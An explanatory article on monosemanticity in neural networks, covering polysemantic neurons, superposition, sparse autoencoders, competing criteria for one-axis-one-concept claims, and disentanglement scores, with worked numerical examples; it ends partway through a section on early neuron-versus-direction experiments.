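# Monosemanticity in neural dimensions: what it means for one axis to correspond to one concept, and how it is tested

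## Neurons, directions and concepts: the background

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, and each position in that list is a dimension, or axis, of the network's internal representation. An axis is monosemantic if it stands for a single concept. For example, it might take high values on photographs that contain a dog's snout and stay near zero on everything else. An axis that stands for several unrelated concepts is polysemantic. A "concept" here is a property of inputs that a judge can call present or absent, at some chosen level of detail ("contains a dog", "contains a beagle facing left"). The vocabulary comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to explain trained networks by working out what their internal parts do.

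Researchers want each axis to have a single meaning because neurons with several meanings make a network harder to analyse. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) point out in *Zoom In* that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the one connection amounts to 25 that nobody can consider separately. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards Monosemanticity* that if each axis had one meaning, a person could monitor a network for a particular concept and change its behaviour predictably by changing one number.

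### From an input to a vector

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. About half of the layers are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), whose units are the neurons that most of this subject concerns. A neuron multiplies each entry of the incoming vector by a learned weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation on that token. One common function, the ReLU, keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons in many current language models are a little more complicated, and their output can be positive or negative. The activations of all the neurons in a layer, in a fixed order, form the layer's activation vector. In the small language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the MLP has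 512 neurons, so each token gets an activation vector of 512 numbers.

Image networks work in much the same way, with positions in the image instead of tokens. InceptionV1, an early image classifier and the source of many of the field's standard examples, applies the same neurons at each position, so each position has its own activation vector.

A neuron also affects later computation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe an MLP neuron in a language model as multiplying a fixed vector by its activation and adding the result to the residual stream, the running vector that carries a token's information from layer to layer. We can therefore ask both which inputs activate a neuron and what effect its output has.

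An activation vector is a point in a space with one coordinate axis per neuron, but it can be measured along any direction in that space. A direction is a unit vector $d$, and an input's value on it is the dot product with the activation vector $x$, $d \cdot x = d_1x_1 + d_2x_2 + \dots$ Suppose a layer has two neurons and a token produces $x = (3, 4)$. The first neuron's direction is $(1, 0)$, and the token's value on it is 3, which is the neuron's activation. The same token has a value of $1.8 + 3.2 = 5$ on the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, which blends both neurons, and $2.4 - 2.4 = 0$ on $(0.8, -0.6)$.

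Much of the field works on the assumption that concepts correspond to directions. In the form that Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, give to this "linear representation hypothesis", an activation vector is approximately a sum of concept directions, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present:

$$h(x) \approx \sum_j \rho_j(x)\, w_j$$

Here $w_j$ is the direction for concept $j$ and $\rho_j(x)$ is its strength in input $x$.

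In some parts of a network, there is no reason to expect the directions that represent concepts to line up with the coordinate axes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) observes that one could apply an arbitrary invertible linear transformation to a model's word vectors, undo it in the next set of weights, and have an identical model with completely different axes. In an MLP layer, however, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes special. This is a reason to look for concepts along those axes, though it doesn't guarantee that they are there. The paper typically reserves the word "neuron" for axes that are special in this sense.

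### Polysemantic neurons

Olah and colleagues found a well-known example of a polysemantic neuron, neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. In the small language model of Bricken and colleagues, one neuron responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server), and Korean text.

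Calling such a neuron polysemantic requires judging that its inputs are unrelated, and that judgement can be wrong. Olah and colleagues explicitly said that the cat-and-car neuron was not responding to a subtle shared property. The images they had generated to activate the neuron as strongly as possible showed eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, co-author Nick Cammarata has since changed his mind and argues that the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars have in common.

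Sometimes the connection between the inputs that activate a neuron is visible only in the neuron's effect on the model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active on a prompt about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron pushes the model towards the token "John". Whether that counts as one concept depends on the criterion for monosemanticity, and several are in use.

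### Superposition: more concepts than dimensions

The best-known explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. The concept directions then have to overlap, because a space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to one another, though it has room for exponentially many that are almost at right angles. If there are more concepts than neurons and every concept affects at least one neuron, some neuron must respond to more than one concept.

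Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn to store concepts this way. They trained a network to compress five synthetic concepts into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When the concepts were sparse, with each absent from most inputs, it kept more than two. Their directions then overlapped, so the presence of one concept made others look slightly present too, an effect called interference.

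*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a simple example with three concepts in two dimensions. The concepts' directions are unit vectors 120 degrees apart, so any two have dot product $-\tfrac12$. An input that contains only the first concept, at strength 2, has values 2, −1 and −1 on the three directions. A ReLU turns the negative values into zero, leaving the correct strengths of 2, 0 and 0. If two concepts are present at strength 2, each has a value of 1, which is too low, but the nonzero values still identify the right pair. If all three are equally present, the vectors cancel and the input looks the same as an empty one. The scheme therefore depends on concepts rarely occurring together, which is the case when they are sparse. If each concept appears independently on 1% of inputs, any given pair appears together on one input in ten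 thousand.

Shi and colleagues also analyze a more extreme case in which two concepts share a single axis, one pushing the activation up and the other pushing it down. If each concept is present 1% of the time, reading one from the positive end and the other from the negative end recovers about 99% of the variance of each. The best linear readout of the same axis recovers half the variance of each, however rare the concepts are. This is one reason to examine the two ends, or poles, of a neuron separately.

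Both examples treat concepts as independent, which real ones mostly aren't. Prieto and colleagues trained similar networks to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appear in passages from Wikipedia. The overlap could help these networks. For example, "December" contributed to the reconstruction of "Christmas" because the two words tend to occur together. If language models do the same, weak activity of a Christmas axis on a passage about December may be part of how the model stores both, and it would be a mistake to dismiss it as noise.

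### Rotation: polysemantic neurons without overlap

Superposition makes neurons polysemantic, but a polysemantic neuron doesn't imply superposition. Take two neurons and two concepts, A and B, whose directions are perpendicular but turned 45 degrees away from the neuron axes:

$$w_A = (0.71,\ 0.71), \qquad w_B = (0.71,\ -0.71)$$

An input with A alone, at strength 1, gives both neurons an activation of 0.71. An input with B alone, at the same strength, gives the first neuron 0.71 and the second −0.71. Each neuron responds to both concepts, and the first neuron's activation alone isn't enough to tell A from B. Yet $w_A \cdot w_B = 0$, and the dot product of the activation vector with $w_A$ gives the exact strength of A, whatever the strength of B.

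(The example needs a neuron that can go negative. Two perpendicular directions with no negative entries can't share a neuron at all, so with ReLU neurons a pure rotation works only if something else holds the activation above zero to begin with.)

Shi and colleagues use this case to distinguish neurons responding to both concepts, which depends on the coordinate system, from concept directions overlapping, which is a property of the representation. Their definition of superposition, taken from Prieto and colleagues, requires every concept direction in the set to have a nonzero dot product with at least one other, and a single decoder to recover every concept to within a stated tolerance. The rotated pair fails the overlap condition, so it isn't in superposition, even though its neurons respond to both concepts.

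Finding the right perpendicular directions and using them as the axes completely fixes rotation. This can't fix superposition, because there are more than $m$ concepts and only $m$ perpendicular axes. A list of the inputs that activate one neuron looks the same in either case, so it doesn't show which problem is present.

### A neuron that training makes polysemantic

Geometry is only part of why neurons are polysemantic, because a polysemantic neuron sometimes gives better predictions. Bricken and colleagues found this when they tried to build language models free of superposition. They even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons still weren't cleanly interpretable. They explain why using a model with a single neuron.

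Language models learn by minimising cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose that exactly one of four equally likely concepts, A, B, C and D, is present each time, and that each is always followed by its own token. Suppose also that the neuron is either on or off.

If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty in that quarter of cases, at no loss. In the other three quarters it can only spread its bet evenly over three tokens, at a loss of $\ln 3$ each time:

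$$L = \tfrac14 \cdot 0 + \tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.82$$

If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always faces two equally likely tokens, whether the neuron is on or off:

$$L = \tfrac12 \ln 2 + \tfrac12 \ln 2 = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

The polysemantic neuron carries more information than a neuron that responds only to A. An on-off signal is most informative when it splits the cases evenly, and a neuron that responds only to A splits them one to three.

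The network hasn't stored A and B in a form that would let them be separated later, so this isn't superposition. The best possible guess about whether A is present, based only on the neuron's state, explains a third of the variance. The example is very different from a real language model, but the failed training runs support the same conclusion. Bricken and colleagues conclude that cross-entropy training will generally favour representing more concepts polysemantically over representing fewer monosemantically.

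### Which cause operates in real networks

The case for superposition looked more settled a few years ago than it does now. Elhage and colleagues said they didn't know how far their results from toy models would generalise. The standard example from a real network was a circuit in InceptionV1, where Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detects cars by looking for windows above wheels. In the next layer, they found the car signal spread over neurons that mostly detect dogs. They interpreted this as superposition, with the network saving neurons by having cars and dogs share them, since the two would rarely interfere.

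Cammarata withdrew that reading in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). The essay argues that nothing later in the network reads the combination of dog neurons back out as a car, so the network wasn't storing anything there. Cammarata attributes the messy late layers of InceptionV1 to faults in its architecture, made worse by weak tools, and reports that 99–100% of last-layer neurons are easily interpretable in a network with the same size and training data but newer architectural improvements. On this account, much of the apparent polysemanticity in language models comes from neurons that start with one meaning and broaden: a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

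If the retraining result holds up, much of the polysemanticity in that network was avoidable. The result doesn't affect the mathematics of superposition. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and Chris Potts of Stanford, in the *Media Monitor* summary, considers it little more than a hunch. Even the companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Superposition is therefore a possible explanation for any particular polysemantic neuron, but it needs evidence in each case.

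### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is the problem, one remedy is to look for a larger set of overlapping directions instead of perpendicular axes. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network, does this by rewriting each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each learned unit of the SAE is called a latent. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from their 512-neuron layer, and did most of their analysis on a set of 4,096 latents.

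The encoder computes how active each latent is on an activation vector $x$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the latents:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

$W_e$ is a matrix of learned weights with one row per latent, $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned offsets, and $d_i$ is the unit vector that latent $i$ contributes. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on total activity:

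$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The penalty makes the problem solvable. Recovering 4,096 unknown values from 512 numbers has no unique answer in general, but it can have one if nearly all of the values are zero. A larger $\lambda$ means fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction.

A latent's activation is computed from its encoder row, followed by a threshold, not from the dot product with its decoder direction $d_i$, so testing the latent and testing its direction can give different results. The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction from few parts but contains nothing about concepts. Researchers hope the parts will turn out to be concepts, and Bricken and colleagues remain agnostic about whether networks are really composed of such parts or whether the parts are only a convenient description. It is also not settled that latents improve on the neurons they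 replace, since Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs.

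## Stating the claim: five meanings of one axis, one concept

Before testing whether a neuron or latent stands for one concept, a researcher has to decide what that means. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper from the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, finds five criteria in current use. Researchers may call an axis monosemantic if it is active on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects a particular concept, behaves in a way that a short description covers, plays a single causal role in the network's computation, or can't be split into smaller components. The same axis can meet one criterion and fail another, so two people who disagree about an axis may just be using the word differently.

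### An invented axis under each criterion

Suppose we run 10,000 photo captions through a language model and record one latent, counting it as active on a caption if its activation is above zero on any token. A thousand captions mention an animal, 400 of those mention a dog, and 50 of the dog captions mention a poodle. The latent is active on 50 captions, of which 45 mention a poodle, three mention some other dog, one mentions a cat, and one describes a container port.

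Coherence is a matter of how alike the activating inputs are, so a score for it needs some measure $s_{nm}$ of the similarity between inputs $n$ and $m$. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, average the similarity over pairs of images, weighting each pair by the axis's activations $a_n$ and $a_m$. In its simplest form, such an average is

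$$\text{coherence} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m}$$

The invented latent would score well, since 45 of its 50 captions mention the same breed of dog. It would score even higher if it activated weakly on the port caption, because pairs that include a weak example get little weight. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) computes similarity from the SAE itself, treating two inputs as similar to the extent that they activate the same latents. If two captions activate five latents each and share four, their similarity on the Tversky index, with each unshared latent at half weight, is $4/(4 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac12) = 0.8$.

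In toy models, where the experimenter knows the concepts, the check can be more direct. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) presents each concept alone, at unit strength, and divides the neuron's largest response by the sum of its positive responses. A neuron that responds at 0.9 to one concept and 0.1 to another scores 0.9, well below the paper's usual threshold of 0.999, though the exact threshold is arbitrary. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) uses the share of a neuron's squared activation that comes from one cluster of inputs. For two equally common clusters and the same two responses, that share is 0.81/0.82, or about 99%, which is higher than the first score because squaring shrinks the smaller response relative to the larger one.

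Reliable detection concerns one named concept $c$ and comes down to two conditional probabilities, precision and recall:

$$P(c \mid \text{active}) \ge p, \qquad P(\text{active} \mid c) \ge q$$

The tester chooses the thresholds. With both at 80%, the invented latent is a good detector of poodles, because 45 of the 50 captions it is active on mention one, and it is active on 45 of the 50 captions that do. It is a bad detector of dogs, because it misses 352 of the 400 dog captions. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues instead compare whole distributions of activations. They use a separability score based on the Jensen–Shannon measure of how far apart two distributions are.

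"Poodles" is an easy short description to find here. In *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), a language model makes this kind of judgement from a list of short text concepts with relevance scores. It names the dominant theme in one to five words, or answers "none", and rates the list from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (one unambiguous meaning). It is told to give more weight to higher-scoring items, so a stray concept low on the list may have little effect.

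To check for a single causal role, the tester needs a proposed causal model of what the network is doing. In the causal abstraction framework of Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, each variable in a simple high-level model corresponds to a group of low-level variables, and a function translates their values into values of the high-level one. For a single axis, with a variable $Z$ and a translation $\pi$, this suggests a swap. Run the network on caption $b$, but overwrite the axis with the value it had on caption $s$. The output should match what the simple model gives when $Z$ takes the translated value:

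$$\text{network}\big(b;\ a \leftarrow a(s)\big) \approx \text{model}\big(b;\ Z \leftarrow \pi(a(s))\big)$$

Let $Z$ be "a poodle has come up". Suppose that copying the latent's value from a poodle caption into a beagle caption makes the language model write about clipped curls, as it should, but copying the same value into a caption about ships makes it write about containers. Nothing about poodles explains the containers, so the latent fails. The only evidence of this second role in the sample was the one port caption.

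Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, use a simpler measure called selectivity. They push an axis to a high value and divide the change in its own concept by the sum of the changes in the other concepts. A low score suggests that the axis may have two roles but doesn't prove it, since a single variable can properly have several effects. For example, a poodle in the caption should make both "dog" and "groomed" more likely.

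There is no standard formula for a useful split, but an inequality captures the idea. Let $E$ be the error with which an explanation predicts the network's behaviour on fresh inputs, at a stated level of detail. The axis passes if no proposed split reduces the error by more than a small margin $\varepsilon$:

$$E_{\text{whole}} - E_{\text{split}} \le \varepsilon$$

The criterion requires fresh inputs and a margin because an explanation with more parts will nearly always fit the inputs used to build it slightly better. Splitting the invented latent into toy poodles and standard poodles gains nothing if the level of detail is "breeds of dog". Splitting it into a poodle part and a port part accounts for the containers, so the latent fails this criterion too.

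### Which criteria make an axis monosemantic

The invented latent has coherent inputs, detects poodles and has a one-word description, but it is still polysemantic on the account in *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*. The paper argues that only two of the criteria constitute monosemanticity. The first is that the axis corresponds to a single variable that causally affects what the network computes. The second is that breaking the axis into parts doesn't explain the network any better at the level of detail the tester has chosen. Of the other criteria, some give only inconclusive evidence of monosemanticity, and others describe properties that are desirable because they make a network intelligible to people.

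There is a strong case for giving short descriptions less weight. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that stays identifiable across contexts, and allows for machine-specific concepts with no natural human description. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) requires a concept to be recognisable to most humans. Under this second definition, an axis could fail to be monosemantic just because people have never had a use for the concept, which seems to be a fact about people rather than the network.

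Coherent activation is harder to dismiss, because many researchers use it as the definition. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, call a latent monosemantic if it activates on a single coherent concept rather than several unrelated patterns. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) defines monosemanticity as activation that reliably corresponds to one semantic pattern, but argues that this requires a structural property of the representation. Its measure of that property had a rank correlation of 0.71 with monosemanticity across 40 combinations of dataset, model and SAE.

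The same axis can be monosemantic on one account and not on the other. The Llama neuron that is active on both John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel pushes the model towards "John" each time. Its inputs have little in common as subjects, so it seems to fail on coherence. But it is monosemantic on the causal account if "the next word is John" is the variable that the rest of the network uses, and no split predicts the neuron's effects better. Conversely, an axis could detect poodles perfectly but not be used by anything later in the network. That axis is coherent, and useful for monitoring a model for poodles, but it has no causally relevant variable to map onto.

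If the claim is about how a network computes something, the causal account seems right. A list of activating inputs shows when an axis is active, but not what the network does with it. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that their own criteria for a good set of latents are necessary but not sufficient for causal use, which also depends on what later layers do with the latents. Mueller and colleagues found latents that tracked one concept but changed several when steered. Shi and colleagues grade claims about concepts on six levels, with accurate recovery of a concept's value at the second level and causal use at the fifth.

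For monitoring, though, the definition based on coherent activation is more relevant, and coherent activation is what many people who use the word have measured. Reserving "monosemantic" for the causal claim is partly a proposal about terminology. Either way, a report that an axis is monosemantic is of little use without the criterion behind it.

### One concept per axis, one axis per concept

All five criteria allow a second axis for the same concept, so "one axis, one concept" is ambiguous. It could mean that each axis represents only one concept or that each concept has only one axis, and some definitions combine these meanings. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, for example, describes monosemantic neurons as having a one-to-one correlation with their input features. Zhang and Wang use separate terms, with "monosemanticity" for one concept per latent and "non-redundancy" for one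 latent per concept.

Researchers working on disentangled representations, who aim to store the separate factors behind a dataset in separate variables, had terms for this years earlier. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss*, call a representation modular if each axis carries information about at most one concept, and compact if each concept is associated with only one or a few axes. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, independently defined nearly the same two properties and called them disentanglement (D) and completeness (C). They added informativeness (I), how well all the axes together predict the concepts. The three are known as the DCI scores.

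D and C both come from a table of importances. The tester trains a predictor for each concept, with all the axes as inputs, and records how much each axis contributes. In the version below, each column adds up to 1.

| | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Axis 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Axis 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Axis 3 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Axis 4 | 0 | 0.75 |

To get the disentanglement of axis $i$, divide its row by the row's total, which gives proportions $P_{ij}$, and subtract their entropy from 1:

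$$D_i = 1 + \sum_j P_{ij} \log_K P_{ij}$$

$K$ is the number of concepts, so here the logarithm is to base 2. Axes 1, 3 and 4 each matter for only one concept and score 1. Axis 2 has proportions of ½ and ½, an entropy of 1, and a score of 0. The overall D weights each axis by its share of the total importance:

$$D = 0.25 \cdot 1 + 0.25 \cdot 0 + 0.125 \cdot 1 + 0.375 \cdot 1 = 0.75$$

Completeness applies the same formula to the columns, with the number of axes (four) as the base of the logarithm. The "dog" column has an entropy of 0.75, so its completeness is 0.25. The "car" column has a completeness of 0.59, and the average is 0.42. Axis 1 has a perfect D score as a dog axis, but it accounts for only half of the prediction of "dog", so deleting it would probably leave some information about dogs in the representation.

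*Measuring Disentanglement* (2020) notes that as the number of axes grows, a perfectly modular representation can be imperfectly compact. SAEs have thousands of latents, so we would expect them to have high D (modularity) and low C (compactness), and Mueller and colleagues found this pattern.

Ridgeway and Mozer argue that compactness shouldn't be a requirement. Their example is an object's orientation, an angle $\theta$ from 0° to 360°. Storing it on two axes as $(\sin\theta, \cos\theta)$ keeps 359° close to 1°, while storing the angle on a single axis puts them at opposite ends. The two-axis version is less compact but more useful, so a good representation of a concept can use more than one axis.

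The DCI scores need some care:

- D depends on the choice of axes. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, point out that a linear mixture of the concepts can score the worst possible D of 0 even though a linear readout recovers every concept perfectly. The pair of concepts turned 45 degrees from the neuron axes is a case of this.
- *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) proves that D and C can both approach 1 while the representation leaves some concepts out altogether. The missing concepts have no importance anywhere, so they drop out of the weighted averages, and only informativeness falls.
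- Modularity and D aren't interchangeable. Ridgeway and Mozer measure mutual information (how much an axis's value reveals about a concept) and penalise squared departures from the ideal case. For an axis with half as much information about cars as about dogs, their score is $1 - (\tfrac12)^2 = 0.75$. Put the same two-to-one ratio into the entropy formula and the answer is 0.08.

### Fixing the level of detail first

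An axis's DCI score depends on which concepts someone chooses as the table's columns. Suppose an axis responds equally to poodles and beagles and ignores cars. If the columns are "dog" and "car", it scores $D_i = 1$. If they are "poodle", "beagle" and "car", it scores $1 - \log_3 2$, or about 0.37, though nothing in the network has changed. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) makes the same point about a unit that responds to cats and dogs, which one can view as monosemantic at the level of mammals and polysemantic at the level of species. Because of this ambiguity, the paper doesn't treat the two terms as fixed formal definitions and only compares groups of neurons on proxy measures.

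The invented latent also gets different verdicts as a detector, depending on the label:

| Label | Captions with the concept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 1,000 | 98% | 4.9% |
| Dog | 400 | 96% | 12% |
| Poodle | 50 | 90% | 90% |

The worst label scores highest on precision alone because moving to a broader concept can never lower precision. Every caption that mentions a poodle, for example, also mentions a dog. A tester who looks only at the activating inputs, and chooses the label after seeing them, can therefore always broaden it until no exceptions remain. Low recall shows that "animal" is far too broad, but the tester can measure recall only by also looking at captions on which the latent is inactive.

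Zhang and Wang therefore define monosemanticity relative to a set of concepts at a stated level of detail. If an SAE has fewer latents than there are concepts at that level, it has to leave some concepts out or put several on one latent. If it has more latents than concepts, some latents will never be meaningfully active, or several will represent the same concept. The no-useful-split criterion also depends on the level. Splitting "poodle" into "toy poodle" and "standard poodle" is pointless when explaining how a model names breeds, but may be necessary when explaining how it estimates a dog's weight.

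### Labels joined by "or"

Even with a fixed level of detail, any axis can appear to match one concept if the concept is defined by listing every input that activates the axis and joining them with "or". The axis then detects that concept without error. Zhang and Wang imagine a latent that is active only on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, about 0.01% of all tokens. This latent is clearly polysemantic, but a judge can call the property "mentions Socrates or Los Angeles" present or absent, and the latent detects it with perfect precision and recall.

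Limiting the length of the label rules out the longest lists, but "Socrates or Los Angeles" is only four words and would fit a five-word limit. Banning the word "or" doesn't work either, because a legitimate concept can be defined with "or", as when we define a sibling as a brother or a sister, and anyone can coin a single word for two unrelated things.

A better test is whether the label leads to correct predictions about new cases. Cammarata later proposed that the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1 responds to a V shape. If this is right, the neuron should also be active on V shapes that belong to neither a cat nor a car, and inactive on cats and cars with no V in view. Neither prediction follows from the label "cats or cars". The tester should also check whether the network treats the alternatives alike. If an activation from a Socrates passage and one from a Los Angeles passage have interchangeable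 effects everywhere, the tester has some reason to look for a variable they share. If not, splitting the axis will improve the explanation, and the tester should count two concepts.

### Whether "a single meaning" has a precise sense

Lewis Smith, who works on Google DeepMind's interpretability team but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that any of this can be made fully precise. In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith separates three ideas that people tend to accept together. The first is that networks represent some or many of the variables they use as directions, which Smith thinks is well supported. The second is that they represent all or nearly all of them that way, which is much more speculative. The third, which Smith calls the monosemanticity assumption, is that each such variable has a single meaning that a person could understand in isolation. Smith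 notes that the first two could be true without the third.

The first difficulty is deciding what counts as a simple concept. "Dog" could be simple, or it could be a compound of all the breeds. If "dog" and "greyhound" are both simple, it is unclear whether one is simpler than the other. Smith describes a network that stores coloured shapes using three colours and three shapes. An SAE with more latents than it needs could learn the nine combinations ("red circle", "green square") instead of the six colours and shapes the network actually uses. All nine latents would be easy to label, but together they would misdescribe how the network works.

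Smith also gives examples in which inputs are a poor guide to meaning. A variable that counts the passes through a loop has one clear job in a program but may correspond to nothing in the program's input or output. In small Pythia language models, Smith found latents that seemed to represent whether a noun was singular or plural in a circuit for relative clauses, but appeared to have a more specific role on the examples that activated them most strongly across the whole dataset. Following Wittgenstein, Smith concludes that a latent's meaning is its use in the network, which can differ between contexts. Smith still finds it hard to deny that a particular latent can be more monosemantic than a particular neuron.

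In the LessWrong discussion under *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, one commenter said that existing techniques can't distinguish a network whose variables aren't directions from one whose variables are directions people can't interpret. Another thought that progress would require a definition of "feature" that doesn't rely on human interpretation. Smith answered that the hypothesis is testable, because a structure that clearly serves an algorithmic function but doesn't decompose into single directions would count against it. Smith's example was work on representations that need several dimensions at once. That line of work had led Olah to acknowledge that some earlier writing on linear representations was unclear.

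In a later review of the essay, Smith said it should have been written more confidently, with "is wrong" in the title instead of "could be wrong". The main reason was a regress, since if a model understands a concept by activating an axis for it, we still have to explain how the axis understands the concept. This is a good objection to treating a labelled axis as a complete explanation. It is weaker against the claim that an axis carries a specific variable and that later layers use it in a specific way, because that claim doesn't require the axis to understand anything.

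The causal account also answers some of Smith's other objections. It replaces "a single meaning" with a single variable at a stated level of detail, which avoids the question of whether "dog" is simple in itself. The loop counter can meet both of the account's criteria even if its inputs have nothing obvious in common. The Pythia latents are a harder case. If a latent represents noun number in one circuit and something narrower elsewhere, then either it is polysemantic or the claim of monosemanticity holds only for that circuit, which the tester has to specify.

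## Choosing the axis to test

After choosing a criterion and a level of detail, a tester picks an axis, which can be one of the network's own neurons, a direction fitted to labelled examples of a concept, or a latent from an SAE. The choice matters because a concept that is barely detectable in any single neuron may be easy to find on a latent or a fitted direction.

### What speaks for each kind of axis

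Neurons are already part of the network, so using them as axes requires no extra training or approximation, and everyone who studies the same model studies the same neurons. To find a neuron for a chosen concept, the tester can run the network on texts with and without the concept and keep the neuron that best separates the two groups. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, describe this as a case of sparse probing, in which a small predictor of the concept can use only $k$ neurons (here, one). They report that Wes Gurnee and coauthors used the method on language models and found middle-layer neurons for concepts like "is Python code", as well as polysemantic neurons in early layers that were active on assorted rare phrases.

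A search over many neurons can also find a match by luck. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons. If the tester has ten texts with the concept and ten without, a neuron unrelated to the concept has a 1 in 184,756 chance of activating more on every text with the concept than on any text without it. If the reverse order also counts, we should expect about five neurons to separate the texts perfectly by chance, so a neuron found this way needs to be checked on new texts.

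A fitted direction can pick up a concept that is spread over many neurons. The simplest recipe takes the average activation vector with the concept, $\mu_c$, subtracts the average without it, $\mu_{\neg c}$, and scales the result to length 1:

$$d = \frac{\mu_c - \mu_{\neg c}}{\|\mu_c - \mu_{\neg c}\|}$$

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that researchers have often found combinations of neurons that encode a single concept. This is a main reason to prefer directions to neurons. Arora and colleagues say that methods that use labels often outperform SAEs in applications.

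Fitting a direction requires someone to think of the concept first, and the direction then reflects whatever differs between the two sets of examples. If all the poodle captions come from dog shows, the direction may track dog shows instead of poodles. A good fit is also easy to get, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions some linear rule will almost always separate 2,000 examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Nor does a good fit ensure that the direction's value stays low on inputs unlike any of the labelled ones. A fitted direction is therefore only a candidate and needs the same tests as any other axis.

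Finding latents doesn't require a list of concepts in advance, so they can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. In the small model of Bricken and colleagues, one latent responds to Arabic script. Its direction gives a weight of at least 0.1, positive or negative, to 27 neurons. The researchers checked the 20 examples that activated each neuron most strongly and found only one containing Arabic. The neuron that correlated best with the latent responded to a mixture of non-English languages. An SAE trained on a second model, which differed only in its random starting point, had a very similar latent (correlation 0.91), so the Arabic latent wasn't an accident of a single run.

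However, an SAE only approximates the network's activations, and training one takes extra computation. Arora and colleagues also point out that one concept can split across several latents.

### Why a neuron's axis can be special

In an MLP layer, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. For example, suppose two ReLU neurons receive either $(3, -3)$ or $(0, 0)$ as input to the ReLU. Both inputs have a value of 0 along the diagonal direction $(0.71, 0.71)$. The ReLU turns the first into $(3, 0)$, which has a value of about 2.1 on the diagonal, and leaves the second at 0. So the value on the diagonal before the ReLU doesn't determine the value after it, as it always does for a single neuron. Because each neuron has its own threshold and mixed directions don't, training can favour lining concepts up with neurons. Arora and colleagues use the term "privileged basis" for a set of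 axes that the architecture favours in this way.

The residual stream has no such step, so its coordinates are as arbitrary as those of the word vectors in *Toy Models of Superposition*. If we rotated everything written to the stream and undid the rotation in every matrix that reads from it, the network would behave identically. Llama's normalisation step allows this because it divides by the size of the vector, which rotation preserves, and its learned scale factors can be moved into the next matrix. Training might still favour some coordinates, but the architecture gives no reason to expect it. Some papers call these coordinates "neurons", so it helps to check which kind a result is about.

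### Two early tests that disagreed

Early experiments produced conflicting results on whether individual neurons are more meaningful than other directions in a layer. In 2013, Christian Szegedy's team took the last feature layer of image networks and compared the images that gave the highest values on individual units with those that gave the highest values on random directions. Both kinds of image set seemed equally meaningful, so the team concluded that meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole, not in individual units.

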